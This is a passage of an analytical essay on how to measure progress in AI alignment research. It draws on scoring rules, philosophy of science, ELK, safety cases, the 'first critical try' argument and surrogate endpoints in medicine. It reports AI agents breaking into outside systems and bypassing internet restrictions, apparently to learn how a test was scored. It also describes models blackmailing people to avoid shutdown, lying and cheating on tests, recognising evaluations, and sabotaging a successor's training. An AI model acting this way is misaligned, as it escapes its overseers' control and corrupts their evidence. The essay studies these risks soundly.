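A forum user has proposed testing judgments like these by taking the results that most people now regard as progress and checking how researchers rated them when they first appeared. This would show whether first impressions last, but if they do, it could be because the first judgments were good or because the community has kept the same prejudices.

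### Rewarding honest judgments without an answer key

Expert judgments may also be poor because the experts are careless or tell people what they want to hear. Economists and psychologists have devised ways to reward honest judgments even when nobody knows the right answer. These methods all score each expert's judgments against those of other experts.

In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, an organiser asks two reviewers about the same paper. The organiser uses the first reviewer's answer to calculate how likely the second is to approve of the paper, and pays the first according to how accurate that forecast is. If the second reviewer answers honestly, the first does best by being honest too, since a false answer leads to a worse forecast. The organiser has to know in advance how reviewers' opinions tend to correlate. Reviewers can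 also cheat profitably by agreeing to approve of everything.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't need that advance knowledge. Each judge gives an opinion and also predicts how many of the others will share it. The score has two parts, one for predicting the others accurately and one for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part is:

ln(share of judges who gave the answer / average predicted share)

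Suppose that ten researchers say whether a new alignment proposal is real progress. Four say yes and six say no. On average, they had predicted that 20% would say yes and 80% would say no. This part of the score is then:

- For yes: ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69
- For no: ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.29

The four who said yes score higher, although they were in the minority. Prelec expects honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who is impressed by the proposal should expect more people to be impressed than an unimpressed colleague would expect. So she should also expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. His proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, and ten alignment researchers probably don't meet those conditions.

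Prelec and two colleagues showed in 2017 that a similar calculation can sometimes correct a majority. If you ask Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also expect most others to get it wrong. More people therefore answer "no" than the group predicted, so the method picks "no".

The method would pick "yes" for the ten researchers. That would be right if the four who said yes had noticed something the other six missed. But the numbers, and so the method's answer, would be the same if one faulty experiment had misled all four. If it had misled all ten, and each had predicted that everyone would say yes, this part of the score would be ln(1 / 1) = 0 for everybody. They would also get full marks for predicting one another, so the results would show no sign of a problem.

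In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described in 2021, each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If she thinks the others are careful and honest, her best strategy is usually to work out the truth, since they will be trying to do the same. Karger's group tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, and people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcome.

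That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people think hard, but it works badly for somebody who knows something the others don't. The expert on the London group's imagined panel who has found a fatal flaw in a method gives it only a 5% chance of working. If she expects the other group's median to be 95%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 95%. Hers is the opinion a company most needs to hear, so it should ask for her reasons as well as her estimate.

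### Predicting results before they arrive

In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. The researchers describe the experiment, other experts predict the results, and the paper reports both. This protects readers from hindsight bias, because nobody can claim that a result was obvious if most experts predicted something else. It can also make a study that found no effect more interesting if experts expected a large one.

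DellaVigna and Pope asked about 200 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a tedious task under 15 different incentives. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy was unrelated to an expert's citations or academic rank. An alignment funder might conclude that she should ask many people and not choose them for their fame.

Researchers can use forecasts to measure how surprising a result is. If experts gave a result a probability p, its surprise in bits is −log2(p). Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a method for monitoring AI systems will still work on a more capable model. The surprise is only 0.15 bits if it works and 3.3 bits if it fails. Yet the result may be more useful if the method works, because it gives a company better reason to rely on the monitor.

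Surprising results can also be useless. If researchers had forecast the outcome of Anthropic's April experiment, a PGR of 0.97 would probably have surprised them, but the method that Anthropic then tried on a commercial model produced no significant improvement. A bug in the test code could have produced an even more surprising result.

To get closer to measuring usefulness, researchers could ask before an experiment which results would change someone's plans. A funder could write down which results would make her stop supporting an approach, and a company could write down which would make it change how it trains its models. If no possible result would change anyone's plans, the experiment is unlikely to help them much, however surprising its results are. Even a result that changes a plan may not be useful, because the new plan may be worse.

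## Does clarifying the problem count as progress?

Some results change researchers' plans without solving anything. A team might find that two problems it had treated as one are different, or that a popular method fails in a case nobody had considered. Philosophers of science disagree about whether work like this is progress.

### What Laudan, Bird and Shan would credit

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that science progresses when new theories solve more problems than the ones they replace, whether or not any of the theories is true. According to Yafeng Shan's *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* (2019), Laudan thought scientists should solve as many important problems about the natural world as possible, while minimising the number of anomalies (observations that don't fit the theory) and conceptual problems (which arise within the theory itself). A theory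 with 50 solved problems and 10 difficulties is therefore better than one with 10 solved and 50 difficulties. Most comparisons are closer than that, and Shan points out that Laudan gives no way to weigh an important problem against a minor one, or an anomaly against a conceptual problem.

Alexander Bird objected with a thought experiment. Suppose everybody accepts a false theory and keeps using it to solve problems. Laudan would call this progress, although the solutions are false too. If a true theory then replaces the false one but has solved fewer problems so far, Laudan would have to call the change a step backwards. Bird thinks science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which doesn't include false solutions.

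Shan thinks both defining problems and solving them are part of progress. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, for example, raised questions about variation and selection that nobody had formulated before, and biologists spent decades working on them. For Shan, science progresses when scientists come up with more useful problems and solutions. To be useful, these must be repeatable, so that other scientists can define and solve the problem in the same way, and must provide a reliable framework for solving further problems and finding new, testable ones in more areas.

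Suppose an alignment team proves that a popular lie detector can't distinguish a model that is lying from one that is mistaken. Laudan's count might go down, because the team has solved nothing and the detector has a new conceptual problem. He could credit narrower successes, such as stopping a small model from flattering users, but researchers would first have to agree on which problems are important.

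Bird would count the proof as progress, even without a criterion for a solution, because researchers know something they didn't know before. But he would also have to count knowledge that has nothing to do with making AI systems safe, so tallying what researchers know would not show how far away a solution is.

Shan would count the distinction between lying and being mistaken as progress if other teams could use it to make further discoveries, but it might take years to learn whether they can. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in the 1860s, and hardly anyone saw their importance until 1900. Shan uses this case against Laudan and Kuhn, who thought a scientific community can tell whether it is making progress. His account gives funders a reason to value clarification, but they may have to wait decades to learn which clarifications were valuable.

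### Turing: proving that no method exists

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method to decide, for any statement in a standard system of formal logic, whether logic alone guarantees its truth. Mathematicians could have recognised such a method without defining the word "method", and they already had methods for some restricted kinds of statement. But to prove that no general method exists, they would have had to reason about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of.

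In 1936, Alan Turing gave a definition that made this possible. He observed that a person calculating on paper looks at a few symbols at a time, writes or erases something, and moves on, following a finite list of rules. He described an imaginary machine that does only this, and proposed that a method is anything such a machine can carry out.

He could then prove that some questions have no method. The best-known version of the argument, which is simpler than Turing's own, asks whether a computer program will ever stop:

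1. Suppose a program H can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H answers that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

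Turing also showed how to turn questions about his machines into statements of logic. A method for solving Hilbert and Ackermann's problem could therefore be used to settle questions that no machine can settle, so no such method exists.

Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier with a different definition, and Turing showed that the two definitions were equivalent. Nobody can prove that either definition captures everything people mean by "method", because the idea is informal. But other definitions have also turned out to be equivalent, and nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that a Turing machine can't do.

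Turing's definition also made it possible to settle older questions. In 1900, Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Without Turing's definition, mathematicians would not have known, after seventy years of failure, whether the method was hard to find or didn't exist.

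### Goldwasser and Micali: what a secure cipher hides

In the 1970s, cryptographers often considered a cipher secure if nobody could work out the message from the encrypted text. A cipher can pass that test and still leak a lot of information about the message. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose a general will send either "attack" or "retreat", and the system always encrypts the same word the same way. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the general's message.

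Claude Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it requires a secret key as long as the message, and no public-key system can achieve it. In work published in 1982 and 1984, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a weaker standard that public-key systems could meet. They required that the encrypted text should not help anyone with realistic computing power to learn anything about the message except its length. Cryptographers often state this as a game:

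1. An attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. Somebody picks one of them at random and encrypts it.
3. The attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. The system is secure if any efficient attacker's advantage over blind guessing shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The eavesdropper in the example would be right every time, so the definition rules out every public-key system that always encrypts the same message in the same way, without anyone having to test them one by one.

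Goldwasser and Micali also built a system that met their definition, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The system uses a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and encrypts one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random number that is a square in arithmetic modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a number that isn't a square but looks like one to anyone who doesn't know the primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could win the game noticeably more than half the time could also tell these squares from non-squares, and nobody knew an efficient way to do that without the primes. A designer who could previously report only that nobody had broken her system could now prove that learning anything from the encrypted text was as hard as a problem that mathematicians had failed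 to solve.

Their definition didn't cover attackers who can get other messages decrypted. If someone multiplies an encrypted bit by a random square, the result looks different but still decrypts to the same bit. An attacker who persuades the owner of the key to decrypt the new version learns the original bit. Cryptographers published stronger definitions in the early 1990s to cover these attacks. The old proof was still correct, but it assumed a weaker attacker than some systems faced.

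I chose these two cases because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a precise definition helps. Some definitions have been misleading. In the 1980s, John McLean described a computer system that met a leading formal definition of military security but made every secret file available to everyone as soon as anyone asked for one. The definition allowed this because it didn't limit how the system could change the files' secrecy labels. To find out how often definitions help, a historian would have to track all the definitions proposed in some period, including the forgotten ones.

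### A builder and a breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried to make one alignment problem more precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The problem is how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible plans, and chooses a plan whose video would look good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video in those cases, the system must in some sense know what really happened. ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

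ARC studies this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it would fail. The case has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely. The first round goes as follows:

1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, in which people can see what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.
2. The breaker imagines that the AI system and people think in different concepts. The system might keep track of what is at every point in space, for example, while people think about diamonds and robbers.
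3. The builder describes the reporter he hopes to get, which translates what the system knows into human concepts. ARC calls it the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes another reporter that the training could produce. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. ARC calls it the human simulator.

The breaker wins the round because both reporters answer every easy question correctly, so their training scores are identical and the data doesn't favour the honest one. If a plan leaves the camera showing a diamond that is gone, the direct translator would report that it is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

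The builder then suggests having a person sabotage the vault and label the results, since she knows about tricks that someone watching the video would miss. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter would do as well in training as an honest one, but it would miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. Two more proposals use AI to extend what people understand, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

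These rounds don't solve the problem, but they give researchers a good question to ask about any new method: what would stop it from producing a human simulator? Bird could also count them as progress, because researchers now know that good answers to easy questions don't guarantee honest answers to hard ones. But the counterexamples don't show how often the methods would fail in practice. ARC studies the worst case because it fears that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before researchers have time to develop another.

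ARC's problem is still less precise than Goldwasser and Micali's. The breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew it was wrong, but the report describes these conditions informally. ARC is looking for a method for which its researchers can't think of a counterexample after trying hard. If they found such a method, it might work, or it might fail in a case they missed. Goldwasser and Micali's proof covers every efficient attacker of the kind they defined, including those whose strategy nobody has thought of.

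### What happened to ARC's problem?

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Soon after the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could still describe a failure for every method it had thought of. Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, a secondary source, reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but that nobody won the larger prizes of $50,000 and $100,000. The wiki still lists the problem as unsolved. Late in 2022, ARC turned to the related problem of noticing when a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason.

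Other researchers have worked on easier versions of the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, started a project on the problem, which its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes as seeming to capture a core difficulty in alignment. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues in the group trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple detectors to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it had trained on.

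Shan could credit ARC with defining a problem that others turned into experiments. But Mallen's group knew all the right answers, and its models had no incentive to hide them. The result suggests that an honest reporter is sometimes easy to find, but it doesn't answer ARC's question about a system that understands things people don't.

### Turning "safe" into claims that need evidence

A safety case makes a broad goal more precise by splitting it into smaller claims. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could use them too.

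*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a detailed example. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The developers train the system through debate to make it honest. To argue that it won't cause serious harm, they have to support four claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
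2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The company's work can tolerate occasional dishonest answers.

The developers also need what the sketch calls a side-claim, which explains why these four claims are enough, and they must address "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the argument. For example, the system might undermine the first claim by avoiding its best strategies during training so that training never improves them. A dishonest debater might undermine the second by making an argument too complicated for anyone to find its flaw.

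So researchers can run experiments on whether a dishonest debater can win with a complicated argument, instead of asking whether the system is safe. The sketch describes its own argument as "not strong with current techniques". But writing it produced new ideas, which became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Shan would count this as useful problem-defining if the research it led to works out.

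In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, making it hard to match the rigour of the aviation and nuclear industries.

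Many of the guidelines are about what a company should do. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keeping tamper-proof records and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises an urgent alarm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought a company that fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice.

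An auditor can easily check whether a company keeps tamper-proof records. To make a safety case, the company also has to show that its precautions are enough. For example, it might claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. In November, OpenAI described gathering evidence for this by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its training systems. If they fail, the claim becomes more plausible, but a later model might still find a way out that they missed.

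### Can researchers count the claims they have settled?

A funder who measured progress by the share of claims in a safety case that researchers have settled could be misled, because the claims depend on one another. If researchers had good evidence for three of the four claims about debate but none for the fourth, that good debaters are honest, the score would be 75%, but nobody would have a reason to trust the system. A team could also raise its score by splitting an easy claim into five.

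The list may also be incomplete. Suppose researchers have dealt with 8 of 10 known defeaters, and somebody then discovers five more. The score falls from 80% to 53%, although the system is as safe as before and people understand it better. A team that wants a high score therefore has a reason not to look for new defeaters. Aircraft engineers have the same problem in principle, but they have a much better list because they have investigated accidents for decades.

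Researchers could try to estimate how many defeaters they have missed, as software engineers sometimes do with bugs. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, so they find 16 altogether. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all defeaters, there are about 20 in total, so both teams missed about four.

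This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Alignment researchers read the same papers, so they will probably find many of the same defeaters and miss the same ones. The true total could be much higher than 20. The estimate is still useful as a warning, because two teams with almost no defeaters in common have probably missed a lot.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

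Perhaps researchers could measure how much uncertainty remains. Shannon's entropy does this for a list of possibilities, each with a probability p:

H = −Σ p log2(p)

If n approaches are equally likely to be the right one, the entropy is log2(n) bits, so four approaches give log2(4) = 2 bits. If researchers rule one out and the other three remain equally likely, entropy falls to about log2(3) = 1.58 bits, which counts as progress if progress is measured by the drop in entropy. But if they discover a fifth approach as promising as the other four, entropy rises to about log2(5) = 2.32 bits, which counts as a setback even though they have learned something and the fifth approach may be the one that works.

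Leaving some probability for approaches that nobody has thought of yet makes the rise in entropy smaller, but the score still counts a discovery as a loss. Suppose each of the four approaches has a probability of 20%, and "something else" has the remaining 20%. The entropy starts at 2.32 bits. If somebody discovers a fifth approach and gives it 15%, leaving 5% for anything still unknown, the entropy rises to 2.48 bits.

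Another option is to measure how far researchers' beliefs have moved, whether they have become more certain or less. A standard formula for this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives 0.42 bits when researchers rule out one of the four approaches. It gives infinity when they discover the fifth, because they now assign some probability to an approach that previously had none.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether anybody is right. If a faulty experiment convinces everyone that one of four approaches has a 97% chance of being right and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24. When somebody finds the mistake, the entropy returns to 2 bits.

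The score is more useful for choosing between experiments when the list of approaches is fixed. If researchers update their beliefs correctly, an experiment will on average lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, and they can estimate beforehand which experiment should lower it most. But a funder who used the score to divide up money would reward groups for testing approaches already on the list and penalise any group that found a good new one.

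## What changes if the verdict comes only after the deadline?

In most research, a mistake that convinces everybody does limited harm, because somebody eventually finds it and the others change their minds. But in alignment, researchers may not discover that a method fails until a system has already escaped their control, and by then it would be too late to use what they learned.

### The argument that there is only one try

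Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*. It has three premises:

1. The decisive test of an alignment method is a system that could defeat any attempt to correct it.
2. Earlier systems differ from that one in ways that affect whether the method works.
3. If the method fails on that system, nobody can undo the failure.

If all three are true, nobody can check a measure of progress against the result while there is still time to act on it.

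Yudkowsky calls the decisive test the "first critical try". He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed the first time, and he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas work. But he writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so a careful company can't wait forever.

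Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for the second premise. First, developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless, so its good behaviour has to carry over to situations where mistakes would do harm. Second, some problems may not appear in weak systems. For example, a system can't deliberately fake good behaviour until it understands what its developers are looking for. He guesses that this problem appears about midway through the sequence. If so, half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after systems had begun to fake good behaviour. The figure of half is only an illustration, since nobody has a list of the problems.

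He accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some of these problems early, as they now do with model organisms. But they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the later versions.

### Why a car crash is easier to test

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he points out that a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one. If testing misses a fault, a few people have accidents, and the manufacturer recalls the car and changes the design. The second and third premises don't apply to cars.

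Karnofsky gives four reasons why an AI system that passes its tests might still be dangerous:

- The system may be good at hiding bad behaviour, like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean while he won the Tour de France seven times.
- It may behave well only while people have power over it, like the daughters who flattered King Lear until he gave them his kingdom.
- Today's systems may lack the abilities that matter, so testing them is like testing a medicine only on mice.
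- Systems far more capable than people may be so strange that nobody can prepare for them.

"AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure", Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay, compared studying the AI systems of the time to studying human medicine using only lab mice, because hardly any of those systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. The comparison is less apt now that researchers have plenty of systems that do. But evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, has worsened what the essay called the Lance Armstrong problem, the difficulty of telling whether an AI is behaving well or hiding its bad behavior.

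The King Lear problem is the hardest to test for. Engineers can test a car by crashing it at full speed, but giving an AI system real power over the world would no longer be a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Karnofsky also mentions, show why testing under real conditions matters. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while the test was running. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road, which was no more dangerous than measuring it in a laboratory.

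### The case for learning from failures

Garriga-Alonso disputes the third premise. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," he writes in a passage that Transformer quotes. He argues that no new model will suddenly be able to take over, because building a model takes so much capital, models improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. In *Alignment will happen by default*, he suggests using each aligned model to help supervise its successor. If each model is only a small step up from the last and every supervisor is aligned, developers might never face a single critical try.

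In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike also predicts that an automated alignment researcher will emerge from many incremental improvements to existing models, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way. Part of his evidence is that one of his own worries turned out to be exaggerated. Several models that companies had trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated in tests, and in early 2025 this worried him enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then added some training examples and rewards aimed at one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. These failures fell to almost zero in the next model and had not come back by January 2026.

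Another reply accepts that there may be one critical try, but denies that researchers must go into it unprepared. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* points out that engineers can trust a bridge without first building the same one a hundred times. But they learned how to calculate loads from many other bridges, including some that collapsed. The comparison helps only if today's AI models are enough like a superintelligence for researchers to learn from them in the same way.

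Hubinger gave Garriga-Alonso a different answer. He agreed that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world. But he argued that developers will use each model to help design the next, and that a misaligned model could sabotage that work so that its successor shares its aims. A later model could then carry out the takeover. If Hubinger is right, the deadline could pass during ordinary research without anyone knowing.

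### Does evidence carry over to the next model?

Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether evidence from one model carries over to the next. Garriga-Alonso relies partly on the absence of takeover plans in models' written reasoning. One commenter answered that a chess program starts aiming for good endgames only once it is strong enough to distinguish them from bad ones. Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would constantly talk about winning. The commenter thought current models have a great deal of knowledge but are still poor at the kind of reasoning that would lead them to seek power. Models' behavior so far doesn't rule out either view.

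Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives another reason why good behaviour might not last. Training might give a system a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce the right behaviour in familiar situations. If the system gained more power or faced an unfamiliar situation, the same drives could produce behaviour that people didn't want.

Small steps should make this less likely, but whether a step is small depends on how you measure it. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, so by that measure the steps between models are getting larger. Indexes based on benchmark scores have risen roughly in a straight line, so by that measure the steps are about equal. Neither measure shows whether the supervisor can still tell good work from bad.

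A gradual process can still cross a threshold, as when a child who grows a few centimetres a year becomes tall enough to reach the medicine cabinet. According to Transformer, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd says that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is "very little evidence" about more independent and capable systems. We could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how little, but only by assuming a number that nobody knows.

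### What is a passed test worth?

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a method will hold at scale, meaning that it will still work on a system people can't correct. If it will hold, it has a 95% chance of passing today's test. The false-pass rate, f, is the chance that a method passes today even though it will fail at scale. After a pass, the probability that the method will hold is:

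(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × f)

- If f is 70%, the result is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or about 37%.
- If f is 10%, the result is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.07), or about 80%.

So the same pass can be nearly worthless or very encouraging, depending on which rate is right. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely would use their average, 40%, and arrive at about 50%.

A failed test is informative in both cases, lowering the estimate to about 7% if f is 70% and to about 2% if f is 10%. Researchers can therefore trust a failure more than a pass, even if they don't know the false-pass rate.

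Researchers can't directly measure how often an early test passes methods that later fail at scale until they have a set of methods that have failed at scale. Before the deadline, they have none. Running the test more often doesn't help, because it measures how often a method passes, not whether the methods that pass will later fail.

Passing five tests may not be much better than passing one. If f is 70% and the tests are independent, five passes raise the estimate from 30% to 66%. But if the tests all miss the same flaw, a method that passes the first will pass the other four, so the first pass raises the estimate to 37% and the rest leave it there. Success on five successive models has the same weakness if people could read and check what all five were doing.

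Trial and error can also make a good test worse. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, defends trial and error but acknowledges that reusing the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of holding, and f, the chance that a variant passes the test even though the approach will fail, is 10%. If the results are independent, a company that tries ten variants of an approach that will fail has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^10). At least one pass among the ten therefore raises the estimate that the approach will hold to only 40%, compared with 80% after a pass on a single attempt.

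### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

It can take years to find out whether a drug keeps people alive, so doctors have long had to rely on early signs that they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. Statisticians call such a sign a surrogate endpoint.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint, such as death. Statisticians usually turn this into four criteria:

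1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because it requires the drug's whole effect on survival to show up in the surrogate. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that the criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as dead or alive. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one drug can be trusted for other drugs only if they act through the same pathway.

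The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. CAST began testing this in 1987. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then gave some of them a drug and others a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate, which was the suppression of extra beats.

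After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs suppressed, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk and the drugs had affected survival only through those beats, deaths should have fallen. Deaths rose instead, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way, which violates the fourth criterion. Fainting and other non-fatal events gave no warning, because they were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths.

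Karnofsky uses drug testing as an example of research in which each stage predicts the next reasonably well. Early stages often do, but in CAST the early result was misleading. American regulators had approved flecainide for a different rhythm disorder in 1985, two years before CAST began, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A second trial, of another drug that suppressed extra beats, also ended early because too many patients were dying.

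*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two philosophers' readings of the case. Howick takes it to show that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about how a drug works. Holman puts more blame on the drug companies' financial interests. His reading is also a warning for alignment, because AI companies run many of the tests on their own models.

Doctors may also have applied CAST's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. So even a direct test of the true endpoint leaves open which other cases its result applies to.

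### Could alignment researchers run a trial like CAST?

About 37 more people died in CAST's drug group than the placebo rate would predict. But the investigators could stop the trial, and doctors could use the result to protect later patients. A misaligned superintelligence would affect everybody, so there would be no one left to protect with what the failure taught us.

Researchers can still run smaller versions of the trial on each new model. Before a company trains the new model, they could choose a set of methods and test them on the current model, then apply them unchanged to the new one. If 20 of the methods fail on the new model and 6 of those had passed on the old one, the false-pass rate for that step is 30%. In the earlier example, a method that passes would then have about a 58% chance of holding. The false-pass rate would at least come from data, but it would apply to a superintelligence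 only if the last step resembled the earlier ones.

Another approach is to have people supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject, while experts who know the right answers check the result. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Critics replied that the two had complementary skills. On one task, the people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The chatbot had read the story, but the people were better at understanding the relevant passage. People would have less to contribute to a system that was better at everything.

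In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky hopes that researchers can use "digital neuroscience" to read a system's aims from its internal workings instead of relying on behaviour alone. That could distinguish an honest system from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. He gave researchers about a 50% chance of achieving a basic version if very powerful AI was less than a decade away. But he noted that if developers keep rejecting systems whose internals look bad, they may end up with one whose internals only look good. The internal signs would then be another surrogate that needs checking.

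### What did the 2026 incidents test?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into real computer systems without permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. It reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

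These incidents are partial verdicts because they were unplanned and happened in real systems. They are strong evidence against the claim that the companies' precautions would keep the agents contained. They also count against the claim that current methods reliably make models do what developers intend. And they bear on value alignment, as Pachocki's essay for OpenAI uses the term, because an agent that accidentally gets access to real systems during a test is in an unfamiliar situation.

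Garriga-Alonso could answer that the agents misunderstood what their developers wanted. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra behaved better when given more explicit instructions, which supports him, although people can't write an instruction for a situation they haven't foreseen.

His claim that people can survive failures and learn from them has held up better. The companies kept control, and Astra passed the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. But Astra attacked outside projects in the institute's exercises, and the September incident came only two months after the break-in. OpenAI may have fixed one version of the problem and left others.

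Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can learn from it. A bridge collapse is obvious, but an AI failure may not be. On 20 July, a week after an attack on Hugging Face ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Some of Anthropic's breaches were about three months old when the company announced them.

The incidents lend some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a system can do harm without hostile aims, since agents were willing to break into another company, apparently to learn how a test was scored. But people could still stop these agents, so the incidents didn't test whether a system would resist correction if it could succeed.

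### Deciding without a verdict

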